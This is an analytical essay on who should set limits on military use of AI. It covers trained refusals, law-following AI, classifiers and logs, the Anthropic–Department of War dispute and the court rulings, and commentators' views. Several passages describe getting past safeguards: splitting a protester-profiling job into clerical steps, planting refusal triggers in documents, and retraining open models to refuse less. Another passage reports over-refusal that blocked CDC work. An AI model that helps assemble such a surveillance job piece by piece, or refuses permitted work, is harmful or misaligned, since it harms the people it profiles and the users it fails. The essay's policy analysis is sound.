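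To train a model to follow such a document, a developer gathers many requests, has people or another model grade the model's answers against the document, and adjusts the model towards the answers with better grades. This gives the model a strong tendency to follow the document, but not a rule that it must obey, so it may refuse a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one, or carry out a forbidden request that is worded in an unfamiliar way.

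The developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, and a public specification may not describe the version that a government gets. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and Anthropic says in it that some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI says it does not supply the department with models that lack safety training.

The department seems to have asked for something close to that. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document released through the lawsuit. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the department agreed to remove the clause. The government's lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the department investigated. OpenAI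 may well be right, but even a rejected draft shows that a customer can try to reduce refusals through contract negotiations.

The government already uses contracts to shape the output of AI models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes standard terms that give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a notice that its model's output appears to break the administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

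When a limit trained into a model fails, the user gets the answer he wanted and has no reason to complain. Outsiders would have to test the version in use to find the fault, and getting access to it is difficult when it runs on a secret network.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) propose training AI agents to obey the law, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. Their "law-following AI" would refuse illegal actions even if they served its principal, the person or organisation it works for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates the proposal, explains that it starts from the law of agency, which assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from a crime by delegating it.

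Such a system would be loyal in everything else. It would help plan a lawful airstrike even if its developer disliked the war, but it would refuse to break into a judge's email even if a minister asked. This makes it harder to accuse the private company that built it of imposing its own values on an elected government.

Someone still has to decide whose reading of the law the system applies. If it defers to the agency's lawyers, it will refuse only what they wouldn't defend. Such a system would have helped collect Americans' phone records for years under the legal theory that an appeals court rejected in 2015. If it follows the developer's lawyers, the company has a veto again. The most attractive option is for the system to predict what an independent court would decide, although no court has settled some questions, such as whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location data. The prediction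 also depends on facts the agency supplies, and a model on a secret network can't check whether the warrant an analyst mentions exists.

The system also needs a rule for doubtful cases. One option is the standard for soldiers, who must refuse plainly illegal orders but may presume that others are lawful. This standard would rarely obstruct an operation, but it would permit nearly anything a competent lawyer could defend.

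Another option is to weigh the two possible mistakes. If *p* is the probability that an action is illegal, the system should refuse when *p* times the harm of wrongly obeying exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of wrongly refusing. For example, if wrongly obeying would be nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing (an invented figure), the system should refuse once the action is more than 10% likely to be illegal. If the ratio were reversed, the threshold would be 90%. Somebody has to choose those weights, and the choice is as political as the wording of a contract. The system could also do the uncontroversial part of a task and ask for written authorisation for the rest, which would at least leave a record of who approved it.

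Some harms would remain even if AI systems obeyed every law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when a human takes it but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A clerk who reads one stranger's public posts does little harm, but a model that reads everyone's may do a great deal without breaking any law written for people. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine.

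### When a refusal could cost lives

The military objects that an operation may depend on the model's answer. Suppose a unit under fire asks for the safest way out, and the model refuses because the route involves destroying a bridge. A commander can overrule or replace an officer who hesitates, but every copy of a model may refuse in the same situation, and nobody at headquarters can retrain it in time. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal might plant words that cause one in documents the model will read. Emil Michael feared something of this sort after the Maduro raid. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, calls the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic excessively punitive but considers the worry legitimate.

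There is little evidence that the government version of Claude has refused a request it should have accepted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that nobody had claimed it had. Such a refusal on a secret network might never become public, but Pentagon officials had a strong reason to mention one during their quarrel with Anthropic.

The objection is strongest against broad refusals in urgent work. It is much weaker against a refusal to compile files on civilians, because that work can usually wait a day for a lawyer to review it. For urgent work, a military can test a model on its planned tasks beforehand and keep a second model or a human team ready. A model that complies too readily can also lead to deaths, for example by forwarding a target that a more cautious model would have flagged.

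### Filters, logs and the developer's staff

A developer that runs the model itself can enforce limits without relying on the model's judgment. OpenAI's agreement is cloud-only, so the model stays on central servers and the department sends requests to it. OpenAI can add classifiers, smaller models that look for forbidden uses and block or flag them, and can update them without the department's permission. It can also keep logs, and it says that its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop".

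OpenAI argues that this arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board. The argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its communications link, but less so for one that is still connected, since a model in a data centre could select the target and send the order. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the computer is.

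Whoever controls the filters can weaken them, and Google has reportedly promised to help the government do so. Filters can also block legitimate work. The Internet Governance Project reports that restrictions meant to prevent work on biological weapons made Claude stop at the word "pathogen", which hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Cleared staff probably have the best chance of noticing a breach, but only if they can see what users are doing. In its principles for national security work, published in July, OpenAI accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited". Its engineers are also there to help the customer, and an employee who reports a problem may lose the company a contract.

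None of this applies if the customer has the model's weights. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Nvidia's models for the Pentagon are open, so users can inspect and modify them. An agency with such a model on its own servers can retrain it to refuse less and run it without filters.

### Limits set by law

Law has the widest reach, because it binds an agency whichever model it uses and whoever supplied it. Courts can order an agency to stop, and officials sometimes go to prison for breaking it. But some of the authorities OpenAI lists are easier to change than others. Congress would have to amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, while the president can replace Executive Order 12333, the main order on intelligence activities, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

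New statutes take a long time to pass. Rules on military AI would most likely be included in the annual defence bill. The House passed its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, but by November the Senate had not voted on its own, and one analyst expected the bill to be delayed until early 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, OpenAI (2026) supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Such legislation would also bind its competitors' customers.

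A law can also fail because nobody able to enforce it learns of the breach. Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House* reports an executive order that requires contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to obey instructions to withhold information that the president considers privileged. A developer that discovered misuse might therefore find it harder to tell a congressional committee.

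### A file on every protester

Suppose 4,000 people march lawfully against a war, and a military security office worries that some of them may attack a base. It buys location data on every phone along the route, then uses a model to match each phone to a name, home address and online posts, and to write a file on each person. The Pentagon did a cruder version of this in the 2000s. Its TALON database, meant for reports of possible threats to military sites, included peaceful anti-war protests, and the department closed it in 2007 after a public outcry.

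Under xAI's reported terms, the office needs only a lawyer who considers the project lawful. Google's contract discourages mass surveillance, but Google could not veto the project if it was lawful. OpenAI's contract is much better here because it covers deliberate tracking with bought data. The office might reply that it is protecting a base, not conducting surveillance, and OpenAI could dispute this only if it heard about the project. The contract also binds only the Department of War, so the FBI could do the same work under its own terms. OpenAI's July principles are broader and rule out using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, but an office that says it is only assessing threats will deny retaliating.

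A model with well-trained limits would probably refuse if the analyst asked for a file on everyone at the march. It would be more likely to help if he uploaded a table of device numbers and asked it to add the household at each overnight location, without mentioning the protest. Another analyst could request the summaries of posts the next day. A law-following model would face the same difficulty, because each step resembles ordinary clerical work and its input may never reveal the purpose that makes the whole project illegal.

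Technical control could catch what the model misses, because 4,000 nearly identical profiles would stand out in a log. A classifier could flag the job, and a cleared employee could ask what it was for. This works only if the log covers all the analysts involved and the employee has permission to read it.

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include peaceful protest. One of its exceptions covers records within the scope of an authorised law-enforcement activity. The office would probably claim that its threat assessment qualifies, and the marchers could challenge this in court if they found out about the files.

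If OpenAI refused the work, the office could run the whole job on an open model on its own servers, where no developer could notice. The only limits left would be the Privacy Act, with its exceptions, and whatever the courts eventually decide about bought data.

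## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Less than eight months later Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This designation means the government has found that a supplier endangers national-security systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all related contracts. The dispute was over two exclusions in Anthropic's usage policy. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government's response was legal.

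The fullest public account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, drew on emails between the two sides, internal government documents and sworn statements.

### From the first contract to the deadline

At first the department showed no sign of distrusting Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers. The usage policy for that work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could enforce these exclusions only as contract terms. It could not see the department's prompts or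 the risk scores that a monitoring program assigned to them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for the department's whole staff. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions.

Starting in December, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He presented these points as what a developer knows about its product's faults, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

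Besides its technical reasons, Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. The department therefore could not expect the ban on autonomous weapons to end just because Claude had improved enough to resolve the technical concerns.

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January required a lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services, which left his officials little room to compromise. In a February statement quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. These were the uses Anthropic was excluding, but the department said it objected to a supplier setting the rule.

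On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar the company from working with the department, its partners or any other agency.

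He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first.

It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere. An official who thought Anthropic might sabotage its own software would probably not want to force it to deliver more, although a customer can both depend on a supplier and fear it. The department never used the act, so no court has decided whether the act could be used to make a developer sell a model on terms the developer had rejected.

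Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He ordered the supply-chain-risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services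 to the Pentagon, from renting computers to Anthropic.

Other agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, the Treasury stopped using it within a week, and the nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them.

### What the department said it feared

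On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. The department would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

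The complaint about an approval role is probably the most serious. Michael said in a later declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic seems to have offered this as flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

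The incidents behind the other complaints are weaker evidence. One Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The department also cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

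Undisputed evidence in the litigation contradicted Michael's main technical claim by showing that Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own. To update it, the department has to accept a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test first.

The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. This is possible in principle, since testers can miss behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

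### The ruling of 27 August

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges to orders under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's public order and the designation under section 3252. She did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

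On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply in wartime. The department could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems under the second law, regardless of the case in San Francisco.

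On 27 August Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Her main finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

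The department said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without going public. Judge Lin did not believe this. The two exclusions had been in force for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk, and nobody had suggested a designation until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael had listed Anthropic's public relations among the reasons the risk had increased. The morning after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with advanced cyber abilities.

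This is strong evidence that the department did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but weaker evidence that it acted because of Anthropic's speech. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei published his refusal, if Anthropic did not accept his terms. He might well have carried out the threat even if Anthropic had refused privately, to force it to give in or to warn other suppliers. Michael's email fits that explanation, since the designation may have been a bargaining tool. But Amodei had already criticised military and surveillance uses of AI in a January essay and a newspaper interview. The president's and Hegseth's posts attacked the company's ideology as well as its terms, so the motives were probably mixed.

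Judge Lin's due process finding depends less on motive. She found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to be considered for federal work without first giving it a chance to answer the accusations. She also found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's mistaken belief that the company controlled deployed models.

Judge Lin also held that the designation broke administrative law. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and nothing in the record showed that Anthropic was such an adversary. The secretary must also determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the department's documents did not identify the ones it had considered. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors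 from doing any business with Anthropic. She rejected one claim, that the president's order exceeded his constitutional and statutory powers.

### The ruling of 25 September and Henderson's dissent

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

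Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Anthropic's later petition to the court, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks may be manipulating it, even if the developer announces the limits and means well.

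The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. They considered it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

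Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that section 4713 required the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, and that the department therefore could not use it against Anthropic.

Both readings are plausible. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one has "adversary", probably to reach more suppliers. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general phrase in light of the words before it. Under the majority's reading, any developer might also be manipulating its product, because every developer shapes what its model will and won't do. A supplier's main remaining protection would be the requirement that the government's fear be reasonable.

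| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the department acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Denied Anthropic due process | A harmless error |
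| Result | Designation and related agency actions blocked | Department may exclude Claude from its own contracts |

The different wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about intent, but not why they disagreed about the department's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the exclusion had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy. The same three judges had already described Anthropic's refusal of the department's terms as the impetus for the determination in an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The two courts were also judging different actions. Judge Lin was reviewing the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all commerce, which both look much more like punishment than a decision about the department's own suppliers does.

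The courts also disagreed about advance notice. The 2018 act normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond. The department provided neither, but the majority called this harmless because notice and a response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Notice could have corrected Michael's belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, although it could not have altered Anthropic's refusal to give up its exclusions, which was central to the dispute. The majority's test also favours an official who has already made up his mind. Hegseth had announced on 27 February, before the formal review, that his decision was final.

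### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's challenge to the September ruling was still pending in late November, when the last public reports appeared. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request. They warned that developers could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

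*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government asked the court to deny Anthropic a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely grant rehearings.

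The government appealed against Judge Lin's temporary order of March, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There is no public sign that the government has appealed against her final judgment of August. A settlement or new contract looks distant. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". He said the department was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities.

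Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's public usage policy, which does forbid weapons development. But according to Judge Lin's order, the company had offered the department terms with only the two exclusions.

The dispute has not crippled Anthropic. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing to date, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Judge Lin had blocked the broadest of the original penalties within a month, so the company's success does not show that they were mild. A smaller developer might not have survived until they were blocked.

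### What the courts decided and what they left open

Nobody disputes that the department may buy its AI from another company. Anthropic offered to help it switch, and Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. If the department had simply let the contract lapse and signed with OpenAI, there might have been no lawsuit. The courts had to decide what the government could do beyond changing suppliers.

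If the September ruling stands, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. This is much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced. A lawyer writing on Mondaq explains that a contractor has to remove Claude only if the department tells it to in writing, and only from work on the contract concerned. An engineering firm given such instructions could not use Claude to write software for the Army, but could normally still use it to design a shopping centre. A contractor might still drop Claude altogether because keeping the two kinds of work apart is expensive.

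Under the August ruling, the government may not use section 3252 to punish a company for criticising it. Taken together, the two rulings mean that the government may not penalise a developer for publicly opposing mass surveillance, but may exclude it under the 2018 act for refusing to permit such surveillance. In practice, an official can usually describe a penalty for criticism as an exclusion for refusal, unless he has made his reasons public, for example on social media.

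Neither court decided whether the disputed uses are lawful or wise. The Pentagon cannot cite the September ruling as permission to build profiles from purchased location data, and Anthropic cannot cite the August ruling to show that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

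## Who should set the limits

The courts in the Anthropic case ruled on what a government may do to a supplier that rejects its terms, not on who should decide how a government uses AI. A weapons maker, a technology analyst, a former White House adviser and Anthropic's chief executive, among others, have answered that question in response to the dispute. Nearly all of them want Congress to act, and they disagree mostly about who should decide until it does.

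### What a decider needs

Legitimacy is the right to decide, and it gives people reason to respect even decisions they dislike. Competence is the ability to decide well, and power is the ability to enforce the decision. An engineer may know when a model is likely to mistake a bus for a tank, but that doesn't entitle her to choose which wars her country fights. A general whose troops surround parliament may be able to enforce his decisions, but he has no right to make them. A judge may have the right to rule, and rule wisely, but still need officials to carry out the ruling.

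Five tests help to compare the candidates:

1. Democratic authorisation: voters, or people they elected, gave the decider this job.
2. Accountability: somebody can find out what the decider did, and can remove or punish him for it.
3. Knowledge of the system: the decider understands what the model does, how it fails and what people are using it for.
4. Independence from the user: the decider is not the person who wants to use the system.
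5. Durability: the limit survives a new president, a new supplier or a new chief executive.

Authorisation and accountability mainly concern legitimacy, and knowledge concerns competence. Independence affects both, because someone who judges his own case has a weaker claim to obedience and is more likely to get it wrong. Someone could pass all these tests and still lack power if nobody carries out his decisions.

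The tests can conflict. Federal judges are independent partly because voters can't remove them, and the people who know a model best often own shares in the company that sells it.

### Elected command

Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, the maker of the Altius drone, argues that companies should obey the limits set by law and elected leaders and add none of their own. He thinks only officials whom voters can remove should decide how a democracy uses force, and that a supplier, which voters cannot remove, takes over part of that decision when it sets limits stricter than the law. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he calls the alternative a "corporatocracy" and says he lets the government decide whom Anduril may sell to.

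Luckey also argues in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that if five suppliers set five different limits, officers would have to check every plan against all of them. Someone would also have to interpret the limits. In a post quoted by Stratechery, he asks whether a system counts as defensive if it protects something during an offensive action. He wants someone whom voters can dismiss to answer such questions.

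Luckey wrote in his post that Anthropic's two exclusions were a position the United States "cannot possibly accept", but he told Axios that someone could probably have got something equivalent by raising the issue more tactfully. If he is right, the United States could have accepted the exclusions, and the dispute was partly about how Anthropic raised them.

His argument is weaker where he treats the president's department as the electorate. Emil Michael did the same when he called Anthropic's position undemocratic. Lawfare quotes him as saying the department would not let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". But Congress has passed very little on this subject. According to DefenseScoop (2026), American policy on military AI relies largely on the Pentagon's own general guidance. In practice, elected command often means the department writes its own rules.

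That matters most for domestic surveillance, because the people under surveillance are also the voters who are supposed to hold the leader to account. A president who can build a file on every opposition organiser undermines the elections that give him his authority. Dwarkesh Patel also rejects the idea that people have a duty to help an elected leader violate their fellow citizens' rights.

Luckey can reply that his rule has to hold whoever is in office. If Anthropic may overrule a president it distrusts, so may a company with much worse aims. This makes his position convincing for ordinary military decisions, such as whether to carry out a lawful strike. The reply also shows that companies are poor guardians of limits that protect voters from their own government, but the government may be a poor guardian of them too.

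### What a government will tolerate

Ben Thompson's argument concerns power. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws and rights hold only while somebody is able and willing to enforce them.
2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are strong enough to limit what the United States can do to whoever has them.
3. AI may become one of these capabilities.
4. A state will not leave such a capability with a company that claims independence from it.

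He concludes that unless a developer in Anthropic's position accepts a subordinate role, it can expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive.

Many readers took this as approval. In an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show, Thompson said he regretted not making clear that he was describing what would happen, not endorsing it. He had used "intolerable" to mean intolerable to those with power. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still think the government would be behaving like a gangster. His belief that an elected Congress and president ought to decide needs separate support, and his argument for it is close to Luckey's.

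As a prediction, Thompson's argument did only moderately well in 2026. The government did try to hurt Anthropic, but a judge blocked the broadest penalties within a month and the company thrived. Thompson can fairly answer that current models are not yet powerful enough to test the prediction, but that means nobody will know whether he is right until models are powerful enough to make the question dangerous.

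Governments tolerate some very powerful private institutions, such as large banks, usually because they can supervise these institutions or take their business elsewhere. An AI developer with several close rivals is in a similar position, since a government could switch to one of them. Thompson's warning applies best to a developer with no rivals. It also gives any developer a practical reason to want legislation, because a private limit that the government finds intolerable is unlikely to last.

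### The freedom to refuse a sale

In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball argues from property rights that a company may choose the terms on which it sells its product. The government may reject those terms and buy from somebody else, but if it then tries to ruin the company, the sale is no longer voluntary. Ball concludes that the Pentagon should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and done nothing more. He asks readers to imagine the military demanding everyone's Google search history under threat of a supply-chain-risk designation. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he sees no difference in principle between it and the Anthropic case.

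Restrictions on military customers are common. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, may come with a list of countries where the customer cannot use it. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that federal agencies most often buy AI as commercial software, under rules designed for purchases on commercial terms. Ball told the Hoover Institution podcast that the Pentagon's clause was the unusual one, because a missile contract does not say that the buyer may employ the missile for any lawful use.

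However, Ball concedes a good deal to the other side. A manufacturer may set a technical limit by saying that it has not certified a jet above a certain altitude, but a policy forbidding the air force to fly higher would be odd. Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons is partly like a technical limit, since the company says its models are too unreliable, but its ban on mass surveillance is plainly a policy. Ball thinks the military probably should not agree to policy limits and companies should not ask for them, although no law forbids them and they are hard to distinguish from technical limits.

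Ball gives the example of a clause that allows a model's use only in wars declared by Congress. Such a clause would have ruled out every American war since 1945, even though it sounds like respect for the Constitution. If Anthropic cared so much about its two limits, he says, it should have refused in 2024 to sell the military anything until Congress had written them into law.

The Pentagon had milder options. Ball suggests it could have issued guidance that contractors should not accept policy limits from their subcontractors, or added a procurement clause banning such limits in classified AI work. Anthropic would then have lost only its classified business.

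Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues from conscience that citizens owe the state what the law requires, but have no further duty to take part in something they consider an assault on other people's freedom. If a statute did compel a company to help, the company would have to obey or accept the punishment for civil disobedience.

A company's refusal amounts to a veto when the buyer has no other supplier. For now, buyers have plenty of choice. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders note in an essay on Schneier on Security that users prefer the best model to lower-ranked ones only about six times in ten. Ball's argument would limit the consequences for a company that refuses, but the government could still get its surveillance from another supplier.

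### Legislation

Schneier and Sanders are less impressed by Anthropic than Ball is. They call its stand "primarily posturing" and point out that tanks and hand grenades don't come with ethical guardrails. In their view, the Pentagon should fight as well as the law allows, and companies will say whatever wins customers' confidence. Neither can be relied on to act for the public, so if the public objects to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, it has to get the restrictions into law. They also want stronger legal protection for suppliers that refuse unsafe uses.

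Several legal scholars reach the same conclusion. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects to setting the rules for military AI through ad hoc haggling. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate". In the Berkman Klein Center's *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026), Alan Raul argues for a national policy on transformative AI.

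Those who want Congress to set the limits have the stronger argument on authorisation and durability. Members of Congress are elected, they vote in public, and a statute binds the government whichever supplier it uses. Congress also exists to make difficult trade-offs, such as how much privacy to give up for how much security.

Legislators know much less about AI than developers do, although they can hire experts and call witnesses. A rule about conduct, such as building files on residents without individual suspicion, would stay relevant longer than one about the models of 2026. A majority can also vote for bad rules. Congress might legalise mass surveillance, and only the courts, enforcing the Constitution, could then block it.

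The usual objection is that Congress won't act. Ball says that "passing a law" has become a joke, and that anybody who wants a result in less than 15 years looks for another way. Thompson accepts the frustration but says that giving up on legislation means choosing to leave these decisions to someone like Amodei. He recalls a social-media post whose author would rather have Amodei decide than whoever emerges from a broken democratic process, and he credits the author with honesty for saying so.

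O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes requiring the executive to get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. A divided Congress would block a deployment by doing nothing, whereas today its inaction usually leaves the executive free to proceed. But Congress would first have to pass the requirement, probably over the objections of a president whose powers it would limit.

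### Exceptions until the law catches up

Dario Amodei claims less for his company than his critics suggest. He defended its limits in a CBS interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), and his argument there has four steps:

1. AI has made a few harmful uses practical before the law has dealt with them, such as analysing bulk data that the government buys.
2. Developers see what their models can do, and where they fail, before anyone else.
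3. Congress should decide these questions, but it is slow.
4. Until it does, a developer may keep a few narrow exceptions.

Amodei put the exceptions at 1 or 2% of what the Pentagon wanted to do, and agreed that a private company arguing with it was "not tenable in the long term". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that the exceptions concern broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military.

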